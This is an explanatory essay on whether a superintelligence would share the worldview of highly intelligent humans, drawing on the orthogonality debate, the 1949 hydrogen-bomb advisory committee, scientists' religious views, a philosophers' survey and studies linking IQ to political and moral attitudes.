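# Would a superintelligence think like the most brilliant humans? Intelligence, worldview and goals

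## What does it mean for a superintelligence to share the worldview of the ablest humans?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine", and *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his description at the start. A program such as AlphaZero plays board games better than any human, but it lacks the breadth to be a superintelligence because it contains no information about the world beyond the board.

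Earlier thinkers asked what gods, angels and extraterrestrials would believe and want, according to *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), and people now ask the same about a superintelligence. With no superintelligence to observe, many people look at exceptionally gifted humans instead. They reason roughly that if brilliant people tend to hold some belief or value, such as kindness, atheism, a political outlook or a love of mathematics, a superintelligence would hold it too, because it would be more brilliant still.

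Thompson (2025) argues in *Solace* that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". Thompson, a consultant who spent years working with child prodigies and their families, cites a century of studies in which children with very high IQs showed an early concern for fairness and for other people's suffering. He adds that the AI system GPT-4 scored above the most gifted of these children on a test of moral reasoning. *Solace* is advocacy, published on Thompson's own website, but others share the idea behind it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that better performance in AI systems would bring morality with it.

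The example of gifted humans can also support the opposite conclusion. Armstrong begins *General Purpose Intelligence* with a list of famous scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton). He takes this range as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently. He and Thompson disagree about what brilliant people are like, but both treat them as a clue to minds in general. Whether they are a clue depends on what we mean by "worldview" and "intelligence", and what we mean by saying that the two go together.

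### The parts of a worldview

An agent's worldview consists of its empirical beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of rock; its philosophical views, such as a view about what makes a choice rational; and its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. A final goal could be the agent's own pleasure, the welfare of others or, in the standard thought experiment, making as many paperclips as possible.

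The inference from gifted humans looks best for empirical beliefs. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the claim that the moon is made of green cheese to make a simple point: a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept it, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions. False beliefs about the moon would also spoil any plan that involves the moon, whatever the plan is for. So where able people agree because the evidence is good, a more able system with the same evidence would presumably agree with them. (It might also have better evidence, and find that the able people were wrong.)

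Two agents who reason without mistakes can still disagree if they start from different priors. A prior is the probability an agent gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Suppose an observation is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. After making that observation, an agent with a prior of 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent, while one with a prior of 1 per cent should move to only about 4 per cent. Enough independent observations like this would bring their probabilities close together, provided neither started at zero, so priors matter most where evidence is scarce.

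Evidence is scarce for many philosophical questions. Häggström mentions the choice between decision theories, which are accounts of how a rational agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, the agent should pick the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, it should pick the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Häggström argues that an agent of either sort would give in to a sufficiently powerful and credible blackmailer. Supporters of functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial rival, want an agent that is immune to blackmail, and an agent that followed their theory would apparently refuse. Clever people support each theory, and no experiment is likely to settle which is right. A superintelligence would presumably understand all the arguments better than any human does, but it is hard to see how we could predict which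 theory it would accept by counting the brilliant supporters of each.

Final goals raise a different difficulty. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else, so new information can often correct it. A student who wants a degree only for the salary has no reason left to want it if she learns that the degree does not raise salaries. It is much less clear what information could correct a final goal, since the agent does not pursue it to achieve anything further.

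Decision theorists usually represent goals by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that a higher number means that the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over all the outcomes the act might have, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Beliefs enter this formula through P and goals through U. Imagine a plan with an 80 per cent chance of producing a forest and a 20 per cent chance of producing a paperclip factory. A conservationist who gives the forest a utility of 10 and the factory 0 gets an expected utility of 8. An agent with the reverse preferences gets 2. If both are offered an alternative with a guaranteed utility of 5, the conservationist will choose the plan and the other agent will reject it. They already agree on every probability, so better forecasts would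 not remove the disagreement.

The formula separates knowledge from values by construction, but some writers think real minds do not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theorists simply assume this separation, whereas in living organisms knowledge and values evolved together to serve survival and growth. It therefore treats the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable point about organisms, but it leaves open whether a machine with a different origin would have to combine the two in the same way.

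Moral realists hold that some questions about goals are questions of fact, because some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. To a realist, "murder is bad" states a fact in the way that Pythagoras's theorem does, as one reader put it in a discussion of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. If realism is correct, an agent that is very good at finding truths might find the moral ones too. Häggström considers a machine whose only goal is to win games of Go, and the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the machine's own utility, the claim is false, because the deaths make no difference to the number of games won. The machine could discover that the killing is bad only if "bad" has a meaning that does not depend on the machine's goal, and the discovery would affect its goals only if it cared about what it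 had discovered.

### What people mean by intelligence

"Intelligence" can mean an IQ score, a general ability to solve problems, or something closer to wisdom.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. A score of 160 is therefore four standard deviations above the average, and on a normal curve about one person in 30,000 scores that high (Thompson gives the figure as one in 10,000). The score shows how rare a performance is, but it doesn't measure a quantity as a thermometer does. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of roughly 195 by this method, and a machine that far surpassed that person would have no meaningful place on the scale.

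IQ tests also leave out much of what people ordinarily call good thinking. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, as he explains in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. By rational thinking he means, roughly, acting in a way that suits one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes the same gap.

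Most writers on superintelligence use "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Müller and Cannon quote, distilled more than 70 definitions into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Armstrong would rather call it "efficiency", because "intelligence" has too many connotations. Bostrom prefers this narrow sense because it is the most relevant one for working out what a system would do. From here on, "intelligence" without qualification has this meaning.

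Some writers use "rationality" or "wisdom" for an ability that already includes good values. Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence* lists "adopting appropriate goals" among our rational capacities. Wisdom researchers who met in Toronto in 2019 agreed on a common model that includes morality and set it out in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*. The later *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* divides the model into moral aspirations and a set of skills for thinking about one's own thinking and taking in several perspectives. On a definition like this, nobody who is indifferent to morality can be wise.

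Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how this thick notion differs from plain problem-solving ability. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, noting only that the man could be superb at prediction and planning.

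The inference from gifted humans to a superintelligence can look valid because "intelligence" has several senses. With those senses spelled out, the argument is that people with high IQ scores tend to be kind, a superintelligence would have an enormous ability to solve problems, and therefore it would be kind. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the evidence concerns how people rank relative to one another, while the prediction concerns an ability outside the human range. One could try to repair the argument by showing that a superintelligence would have more of whatever IQ tests measure, and that its effect on values continues beyond the human range. A correlation between children's test scores and their kindness would not establish either of these substantial claims.

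Another mistake is to assume, without giving a reason, that a machine that outperformed everyone at science and strategy would also be morally wiser than any human. Given that assumption, one can validly argue that a superintelligence would care about others, because wise beings do. Bostrom's own definitions show how easy it is to make this assumption. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence surpasses us, and his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) again counts wisdom as part of intelligence. His 2012 definition, by contrast, covers only prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

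Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for catastrophe also relies on two meanings of intelligence. In their view, it needs broad, humanlike general intelligence to make the machine uncontrollable, but merely instrumental intelligence to make it indifferent to ethics. The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on similar grounds. Its table rates absurd final goals as "likely" if intelligence is skill at means-ends reasoning, "unclear" if it is a single quantity like IQ, and "highly unlikely" if it covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including reflection on one's own goals. The essay describes these ratings as vague and subjective.

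Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and he separates the ability to consider a moral claim from accepting it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether it is better to keep promises, but whether it would accept that it is better depends on whether the claim is true, given what "better" means. This seems right, and it leaves the question of whether a mind that can reflect on ethics would revise its goals as a result, as humans sometimes do. Müller and Cannon expect that it would, but no definition of intelligence will settle the question.

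### How strong is the link supposed to be?

The claim that intelligence and kindness go together could mean that intelligence makes kindness inevitable, that it makes kindness more likely, or only that the two happen to occur together in humans. Different evidence would count for or against each of these.

If intelligence requires a particular worldview, then every superintelligence must have it, and one possible superintelligence without it is enough to refute the claim. Thompson comes close to this position when he describes intelligence and goodness as inseparable, although he allows that trauma can corrupt a brilliant mind. Bostrom rejects it with his orthogonality thesis, which states that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.

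In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, defends the more modest claim about likelihood. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin, but he thinks such combinations are unusual and usually take some effort to produce. He calls this view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the right angle implied by the orthogonality thesis. His main evidence is the Second World War, in which, by his account, most first-rate scientists opposed the Nazis, with few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. One or two counterexamples don't refute a claim about likelihood. But all his cases are human, which limits what they can show about a superintelligence, and Aaronson himself presents the essay as an emotional answer to an emotional question.

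Intelligence may accompany certain values in humans only because of some third factor. Perhaps children who do well on tests also tend to have secure homes and attentive teachers, which make them kind. Or perhaps intelligence makes people kinder only because they already have a capacity for sympathy, which it can extend to strangers. In either case the correlation would be real, but it wouldn't support a prediction about a machine that lacked the homes, the teachers and the sympathy. Bostrom gives a reason to take this possibility seriously when he argues that all human minds form a small, tight cluster among the minds that could exist. He writes that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. A pattern within the cluster may depend on something that all humans share. Finding out how much of that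 an AI system would share partly requires evidence from AI systems.

People who know this debate well still confuse possibility with likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll that asked members of the effective altruism community, where the orthogonality thesis is a familiar idea, what the thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, which is a far stronger claim than that almost any combination is possible. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose the weaker and more accurate reading. The samples are small and the results evidently depend on phrasing, but the distinction is sound, because an argument that a paperclip maximiser could exist gives almost no information about how probable one is.

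The likelihood claim could also be true for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the possibility that friendly goals will prove about as easy to build into a machine as any others. Nearly all developers would want such goals, so most advanced systems would have them. Great intelligence and concern for humans would then usually go together, even though the concern came from the developers and not from the intelligence.

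## What have the most capable thinkers believed, and did they agree?

Scientists and mathematicians are the stereotypical examples of highly intelligent people, and Armstrong observes that their morality and ethics have been "all over the map". He puts the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on the political left and the mathematician John von Neumann on the right, and calls the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. He also names a few who did evil, including Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological experiments on prisoners during the Second World War, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. He adds that many other scientists held the conventional views of their society.

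A list like this can refute the claim that great intelligence always makes people humane, but it can't show how common the exceptions are. If 900 of 1,000 eminent scientists were humane, the other 100 would supply more than enough names for a list of villains. So would the other 500 if only half were humane. Armstrong could have written the same paragraph in either case, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

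His short verdicts also leave out the evidence for them. He calls Newton vindictive, presumably because of quarrels such as the one with Leibniz over who invented calculus. (The Royal Society appointed a committee on the dispute, and Newton, the society's president, secretly wrote the committee's report in his own favour.) He counts Einstein as a humanitarian "outside of his private life", so that verdict depends on which part of Einstein's life we look at.

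A bare list also doesn't explain why two people differed. Oppenheimer and von Neumann might have wanted different things, or wanted the same things but expected different results from the same policies. Only the first would be a disagreement about final goals. The debate over the hydrogen bomb is a good case for telling the two apart, because the participants had much the same technical knowledge and several had to write down their reasons.

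### The physicists and the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists in the 1940s called the "super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the super at top speed. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, answered on 30 October.

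The members who attended agreed on the technical questions. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They also saw that the bomb's power would have no natural upper limit, because its makers could always add more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A version small enough for an aircraft to carry would still be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

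None of them endorsed the project, but they split over what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, called the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" in their own annex and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in renouncing such weapons. According to the committee's summary, the minority wanted the American commitment to depend on how the Soviet government responded.

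So the two men who used the more absolute moral language made the more conditional recommendation. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes Fermi as opposing the weapon whatever the Soviets might do. That description fits the annex's tone better than its proposal. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Fermi summarized his position as "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) presents the hearing in edited form.

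Both annexes combine predictions with moral judgements. The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have a super within ten years, and expected America's stock of atomic bombs to be an adequate reply if they used one. Fermi and Rabi expected that the United States could detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. More information could have corrected any of these predictions. The Soviets tested a bomb containing fusion fuel in 1953 and a more advanced two-stage design in 1955, which settled the question of timing.

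The moral judgement was that nobody should create a weapon whose use meant slaughtering civilians on this scale, even enemy civilians. A forecast of Soviet behaviour doesn't bear directly on that judgement. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the committee's advice rested mainly on a feeling that the existence of these weapons would be disadvantageous, not on doubts about feasibility. But "disadvantageous" again combines a forecast of what the weapons would do with a judgement about how bad that would be.

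Oppenheimer's later change of mind shows how hard it is to separate goals from beliefs about facts. According to Milestone Documents, he dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after the physicist Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that it was possible, largely because he now regarded Soviet success as inevitable. This suggests that his goals stayed the same and he was responding to new facts. But the annex he signed in 1949 said that a super bomb "should never be produced". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he first testified that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, then admitted that the annex opposed the whole programme. His principle may have been weaker than the wording suggested, or he may have given it up.

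Teller had made a different prediction in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Anyone who believed this would see little point in the pledge that Fermi and Rabi later proposed. Teller didn't reject international control as an aim, and in the same letter he argued that such control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger. He and Fermi therefore disagreed at least partly about what would happen, and a better forecaster could reduce that kind of disagreement.

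By 1954 Teller also distrusted Oppenheimer personally. Time reported his testimony that he had "thoroughly disagreed" with Oppenheimer on many issues and would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that this testimony separated him from most American physicists but not from his Hungarian friends, including Eugene Wigner and von Neumann.

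Von Neumann held the most extreme position of the group. He is also the person people mention most often as a human who resembled a superintelligence. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's might indicate a species superior to man, according to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's (1957) obituary for Life magazine.

According to Blair, von Neumann reasoned that the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He concluded that world government was inevitable but could never come about while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. He expected war with the Soviet Union sooner or later, and he urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had any of their own.

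The best-known evidence of von Neumann's hard line is a remark that begins, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book about von Neumann and game theory, says that Life quoted it in 1950, but the Life article containing it is Blair's 1957 obituary of von Neumann. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but doesn't name anyone who heard it, and von Neumann was no longer alive to correct him. Blair also made at least one simple error, giving von Neumann's age at death as 54 instead of 53. We should therefore treat the exact words with caution. The hard line is easier to establish, because von Neumann described himself to a Senate committee as violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most.

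A made-up calculation shows how much von Neumann's position could depend on a forecast. Suppose that attacking at once would certainly kill 50 million people, while waiting carries a probability p of a later war that kills 500 million. Someone who wants only to minimise expected deaths should attack if p is above 10 per cent and wait if it is below. Von Neumann thought war was inevitable, which puts p close to 100 per cent. Someone with the same goal who put p at 5 per cent would wait. But someone who believes it is always wrong to kill civilians deliberately would refuse to attack at any value of p. The Cold War ended without the war that von Neumann expected. That one outcome doesn't prove his estimate was unreasonable, but it gives us no reason to defer to it.

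It is tempting to explain the views of Teller and von Neumann by their Hungarian childhoods and their early experience of communism. Leo Szilard, another physicist from Budapest, spoils the explanation. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he persuaded Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. With Germany defeated, he organised a petition in July 1945 that urged President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had rejected detailed public terms for surrender. About 70 scientists signed. Teller declined to, and Oppenheimer and Fermi had just served on a panel that recommended military use. (At least one legal scholar has since listed Szilard among the advocates of preventive war, a claim that a specialist on Szilard's life has flatly rejected.)

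Einstein took no part in building the bomb and spent much of his last decade campaigning for world government. He and von Neumann agreed that independent nations with nuclear weapons could not go on as before, but differed on whether to create a new order by agreement or by force. After Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime bomb project had helped to found, took a position closer to Einstein's, arguing that no weapon could give a nation security.

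In the late 1940s, the philosopher and logician Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. *Russell and Preventive War* argues that many critics have missed the conditional nature of this proposal and misread it as a call for an immediate attack. Still, Russell said in 1959 that he had been prepared to go to war if the Soviets refused. By then he was leading the British campaign for nuclear disarmament. The Soviets had since acquired a nuclear arsenal, so carrying out a threat he had once thought worth the risk would now mean mutual destruction. He could therefore have changed his position without changing his goals.

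Historians have not settled who was right. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition was basically correct. That judgement depends in part on how the Soviets would have responded to American restraint, which we can't observe.

### God and the structure of reality

Brilliant contemporaries disagreed about religion too. Newton wrote well over a million words on theology and a great many more on alchemy, most of which he never published. He concluded that the doctrine of the Trinity was a corruption of early Christianity, but kept this to himself because it could have cost him his post at Cambridge. Leibniz, his rival over calculus, wrote in defence of the Trinity. Newton's interest in alchemy was more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because chemists had no theory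 of the elements that ruled out turning one metal into another. Later evidence supplied one, but no comparable discovery has settled the question of the Trinity.

In the 1940s the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton employed Einstein, von Neumann and the logician Kurt Gödel. Einstein said he believed in Spinoza's God, who is revealed in the order of nature and takes no interest in what people do. Gödel believed in a personal God and wrote that his theism followed Leibniz rather than Spinoza. Von Neumann came from a Jewish family, never practised Judaism and became a Catholic, although his divorce kept him from the sacraments for almost 19 years. When he was dying of cancer he asked for a priest who would be "intellectually compatible", according to Blair, and after some weeks of instruction he began to receive the sacraments again. Norman Macrae's biography links this to Pascal's wager,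 the argument that belief is the safer bet because an unbeliever who is wrong risks eternal damnation. If so, von Neumann may have returned to the Church without becoming much more confident that its teachings were true.

Gödel also tried to prove that God exists. He defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property. He assumed that for any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and that a positive property entails only positive properties. If a positive property were impossible to have, it would entail every property, including its own negation. Its negation would then be positive too, which contradicts the first assumption, so every positive property is possible. Gödel counted being God-like as positive, so a God-like being is possible. He also counted necessary existence as positive, so a God-like being, if there were one, would exist necessarily.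 In the modal logic he used (a logic of possibility and necessity), whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so he concluded that a God-like being exists.

Computer scientists have confirmed by machine that God's existence follows from a slightly revised set of Gödel's axioms, but this does not show that the axioms are true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel showed that they also imply that everything true is necessarily true, which would mean, for example, that you could not have eaten a different breakfast today. Many philosophers would rather reject an axiom than accept this. Gödel's ability is a good reason to trust his reasoning from the axioms, but a much weaker reason to trust the axioms themselves. His ability also did not keep all his everyday beliefs sound. He died of malnutrition in 1978 because he feared that someone would poison his food.

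Christopher Langan is famous for his reported IQ, which journalists have put at 195 or higher. He worked for years as a bouncer and developed what he calls the Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe. In this theory, reality is a kind of language that describes and processes itself, so mind and the physical world are fundamentally the same thing. Langan believes it lets him prove the existence of God and an afterlife. Physicists and philosophers have mostly ignored the theory, which has produced no confirmed predictions that would give them a reason to take it up. Scores as high as his are also close to meaningless, for the reasons given earlier about ranking people at the far end of a scale. His case shows that a person can do extraordinarily well on tests and arrive at a metaphysics that almost nobody else accepts, but not whether high scorers in general are drawn to such theories.

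### What professional philosophers think

A survey avoids the problem of choosing which thinkers to include. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked 7,685 academic philosophers about their views, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Most philosophers in the sample belong to the English-speaking, analytic tradition. The survey didn't measure intelligence, but the respondents debate such questions professionally.

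About 67 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19 per cent towards theism. They favoured moral realism over anti-realism by 62 per cent to 26. They split almost evenly over whether a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, with 41 per cent thinking it does and 39 per cent thinking it doesn't. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided.

The survey also asked about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

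Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. People who take only the opaque box then receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the predictor has already acted and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both than if you take one.

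Among the philosophers who answered, 39 per cent chose two boxes, 31 per cent chose one, and 30 per cent gave some other answer. About 40 per cent of all respondents skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. This disagreement is unlike the one over the hydrogen bomb, because everyone knows what the boxes may contain and how reliable the predictor is, and prefers more money to less. They disagree about what it is rational to do. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) continues the argument more than 50 years after Nozick's paper.

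One might hope that the people who know most about a question would agree more. Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with everyone else, leaving out the "other" answers:

| Question | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? (share choosing theism) | 78% of philosophers of religion | 17% |
| Newcomb's problem (share choosing one box) | 23% of decision theorists | 46% |

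The result on God is probably weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because people who already believe in God have more reason to study the philosophy of religion. It is less obvious why two-boxers would be drawn to decision theory, so training in that field may have changed some minds, although only 48 respondents listed it as a speciality. Bourget and Chalmers stress that their data can't show the direction of influence, or whether the specialists are closer to the truth. Their list of statistically significant specialist effects has no entry for moral realism.

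Most decision theorists on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, disagree with the academics about Newcomb's problem and favour taking one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, posted there, raises the question of why the two groups disagree so much. Opinion among the academics seems stable. Bourget and Chalmers found that the balance between one box and two had not changed among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. In the 2020 survey, 70 per cent of respondents also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

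### Objections to learning from these cases

The individuals discussed here were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often brilliant people disagree. Statistical studies of IQ are better suited to that question. Selection is less of a problem for the advisory committee and the survey, because nobody chose the people in them to illustrate a disagreement. The committee even gives some support to the view that intelligence leads people to agree, since all eight members who took part opposed an all-out effort to build the super.

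Fame is also a poor measure of intelligence. It depends on luck, timing and working in a field that the public notices, and Edison is on Armstrong's list at least as much for his business success as for his intellect. But the disagreement isn't confined to the less able people on the list. It includes von Neumann, Fermi, Einstein and Gödel, and it is hard to find a serious ranking of twentieth-century scientific minds that would exclude them. A stronger objection is that these people were brilliant at mathematics and physics but may have been ordinary judges of politics or religion, whereas a superintelligence would by definition be outstanding at those too. Their disagreements therefore don't show that several superintelligences would disagree, but they do show that we can't infer a superintelligence's politics from the politics of great physicists, as the argument from gifted humans requires.

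Thinkers of the same period also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton and Leibniz argued about the nature of God but never about whether there was one, and very few European scientists of their day questioned God's existence. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey are atheists. Following the consensus of brilliant people would have led us to opposite conclusions about God's existence in 1700 and 2020.

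Suppose that an able person is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. If we start out 50 per cent confident in the claim, one such endorsement should move us to 80 per cent, and a second, independent one to about 94 per cent. But if both people absorbed the claim from the same teachers, the second endorsement adds nothing and we should stay at 80 per cent or below. The eight advisers of 1949 worked in related fields, lived in one country and had spent two days talking to each other, so their agreement should count for a good deal less than eight separate opinions. A shared education should make people more likely to agree, so when Szilard and von Neumann, or Einstein and Gödel, still disagreed strongly, we have some reason to think that their intelligence was not enough to settle the matter.

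## Does measured intelligence predict people's beliefs and values?

Psychologists find out how common a view is among intelligent people by giving a large group an intelligence test and asking them about politics, morality or religion. In this section, "intelligence" means the score on such a test.

Psychologists usually report the result as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that the test score and the attitude have no straight-line relationship. Many of the correlations below are close to 0.2 or −0.2. If r is 0.2 and both measures follow a normal curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher test score will also hold the attitude more strongly about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

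### Politics

In the 1987–88 school year, German psychologists tested 7,023 third-graders. They selected the children with IQs of 130 or more and a comparison group of children with average IQs from similar homes and schools, then tested both groups again six years later. *Exploring exceptional minds*, by Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost, describes the politics of both groups at about age 43, when 87 gifted adults, with an average IQ of 136, and 71 adults from the comparison group answered a questionnaire.

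The participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). The gifted adults averaged 4.40 and the others 4.84, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. At face value, a random gifted participant would be to the left of a random average one about 58 per cent of the time. The gap was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. It had only about a 37 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

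They also measured support for economic libertarianism, conservatism, socialism and liberalism separately. The only clear difference was in conservatism among men, with the gifted group scoring 2.45 out of 5 and the average group 2.93. Gifted women scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on conservatism than women in the average group. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and call for replication.

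Larger studies tend to find that more intelligent people lean left. A meta-analysis by Onraet and colleagues, cited by Krolo and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing attitudes. The Marburg gap is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.13, which is compatible with that result.

But "left" and "right" each cover views on several questions. In the 2012 American National Election Study, intelligence had a correlation of 0.22 with socially liberal views. On economic matters, a meta-analysis by Jedinger and Burger found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative (r = 0.07), though correlations in individual studies have ranged from −0.13 to 0.25. High scorers therefore seem, on average, a little more socially liberal and perhaps a little more supportive of free markets, a combination that doesn't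 fit either end of a left-right scale.

Schooling seems to affect whether intelligence predicts social attitudes. Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota between the ages of 17 and 29. A questionnaire measured their traditional values with questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline. At 17, intelligence did not predict their answers. Among those who went to college, the most intelligent then moved furthest from traditional views, while intelligence did not measurably predict how views changed among those who never went. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports a similar pattern among 3,291 of the participants' parents.

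One explanation is that college teaches people to question tradition, and able students learn to do this best. Another is that able students are quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige on campus and to adopt them. If the second explanation is right, equally able students at a strict religious college might become more traditional. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, or whether college caused the change. For example, people who skip college tend to marry and have children earlier, which may make them more conventional. The sample was also mostly white and came from one region of the United States.

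Families are another possible cause, since parents influence both how long their children study and what they believe. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* therefore compares British siblings. Graduates' attitudes changed between youth and adulthood, often more than non-graduates' did or in the opposite direction. It is therefore plausible that university itself has an effect, although the different jobs graduates enter and the different people they meet could also explain the change.

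### Moral principles and moral behaviour

Zakharin and Bates (2025) found that more intelligent people endorsed moral principles less strongly, the opposite of what we might expect if smarter people are kinder, as Thompson claims. They studied two samples of British adults, 1,320 people in all, who took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and answered a questionnaire on six "moral foundations". These are supposed to be the basic intuitions behind people's moral judgements: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

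People with higher test scores endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly. The abstract, reprinted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care as *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025), gives coefficients of about −0.25 for the foundations that bind groups together and −0.19 for care and equality. A coefficient of −0.19 means that someone one standard deviation more intelligent will, on average, score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The results were almost the same in the second sample, for which the researchers had registered their predictions in advance. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, lists the main weaknesses: participants reported their own moral values, they all came from one country, and the data can't show whether intelligence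 weakens moral intuitions or something else explains the link.

Principles can also conflict, and a person then has to decide which to follow. In the best-known test case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you sacrifice one. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, generally approve of the sacrifice, while people who think rights take priority often reject it. According to a popular theory in psychology, people reach the consequentialist answer through deliberate reasoning and the other through an emotional reaction. This suggests that better reasoners would choose to save the five more often.

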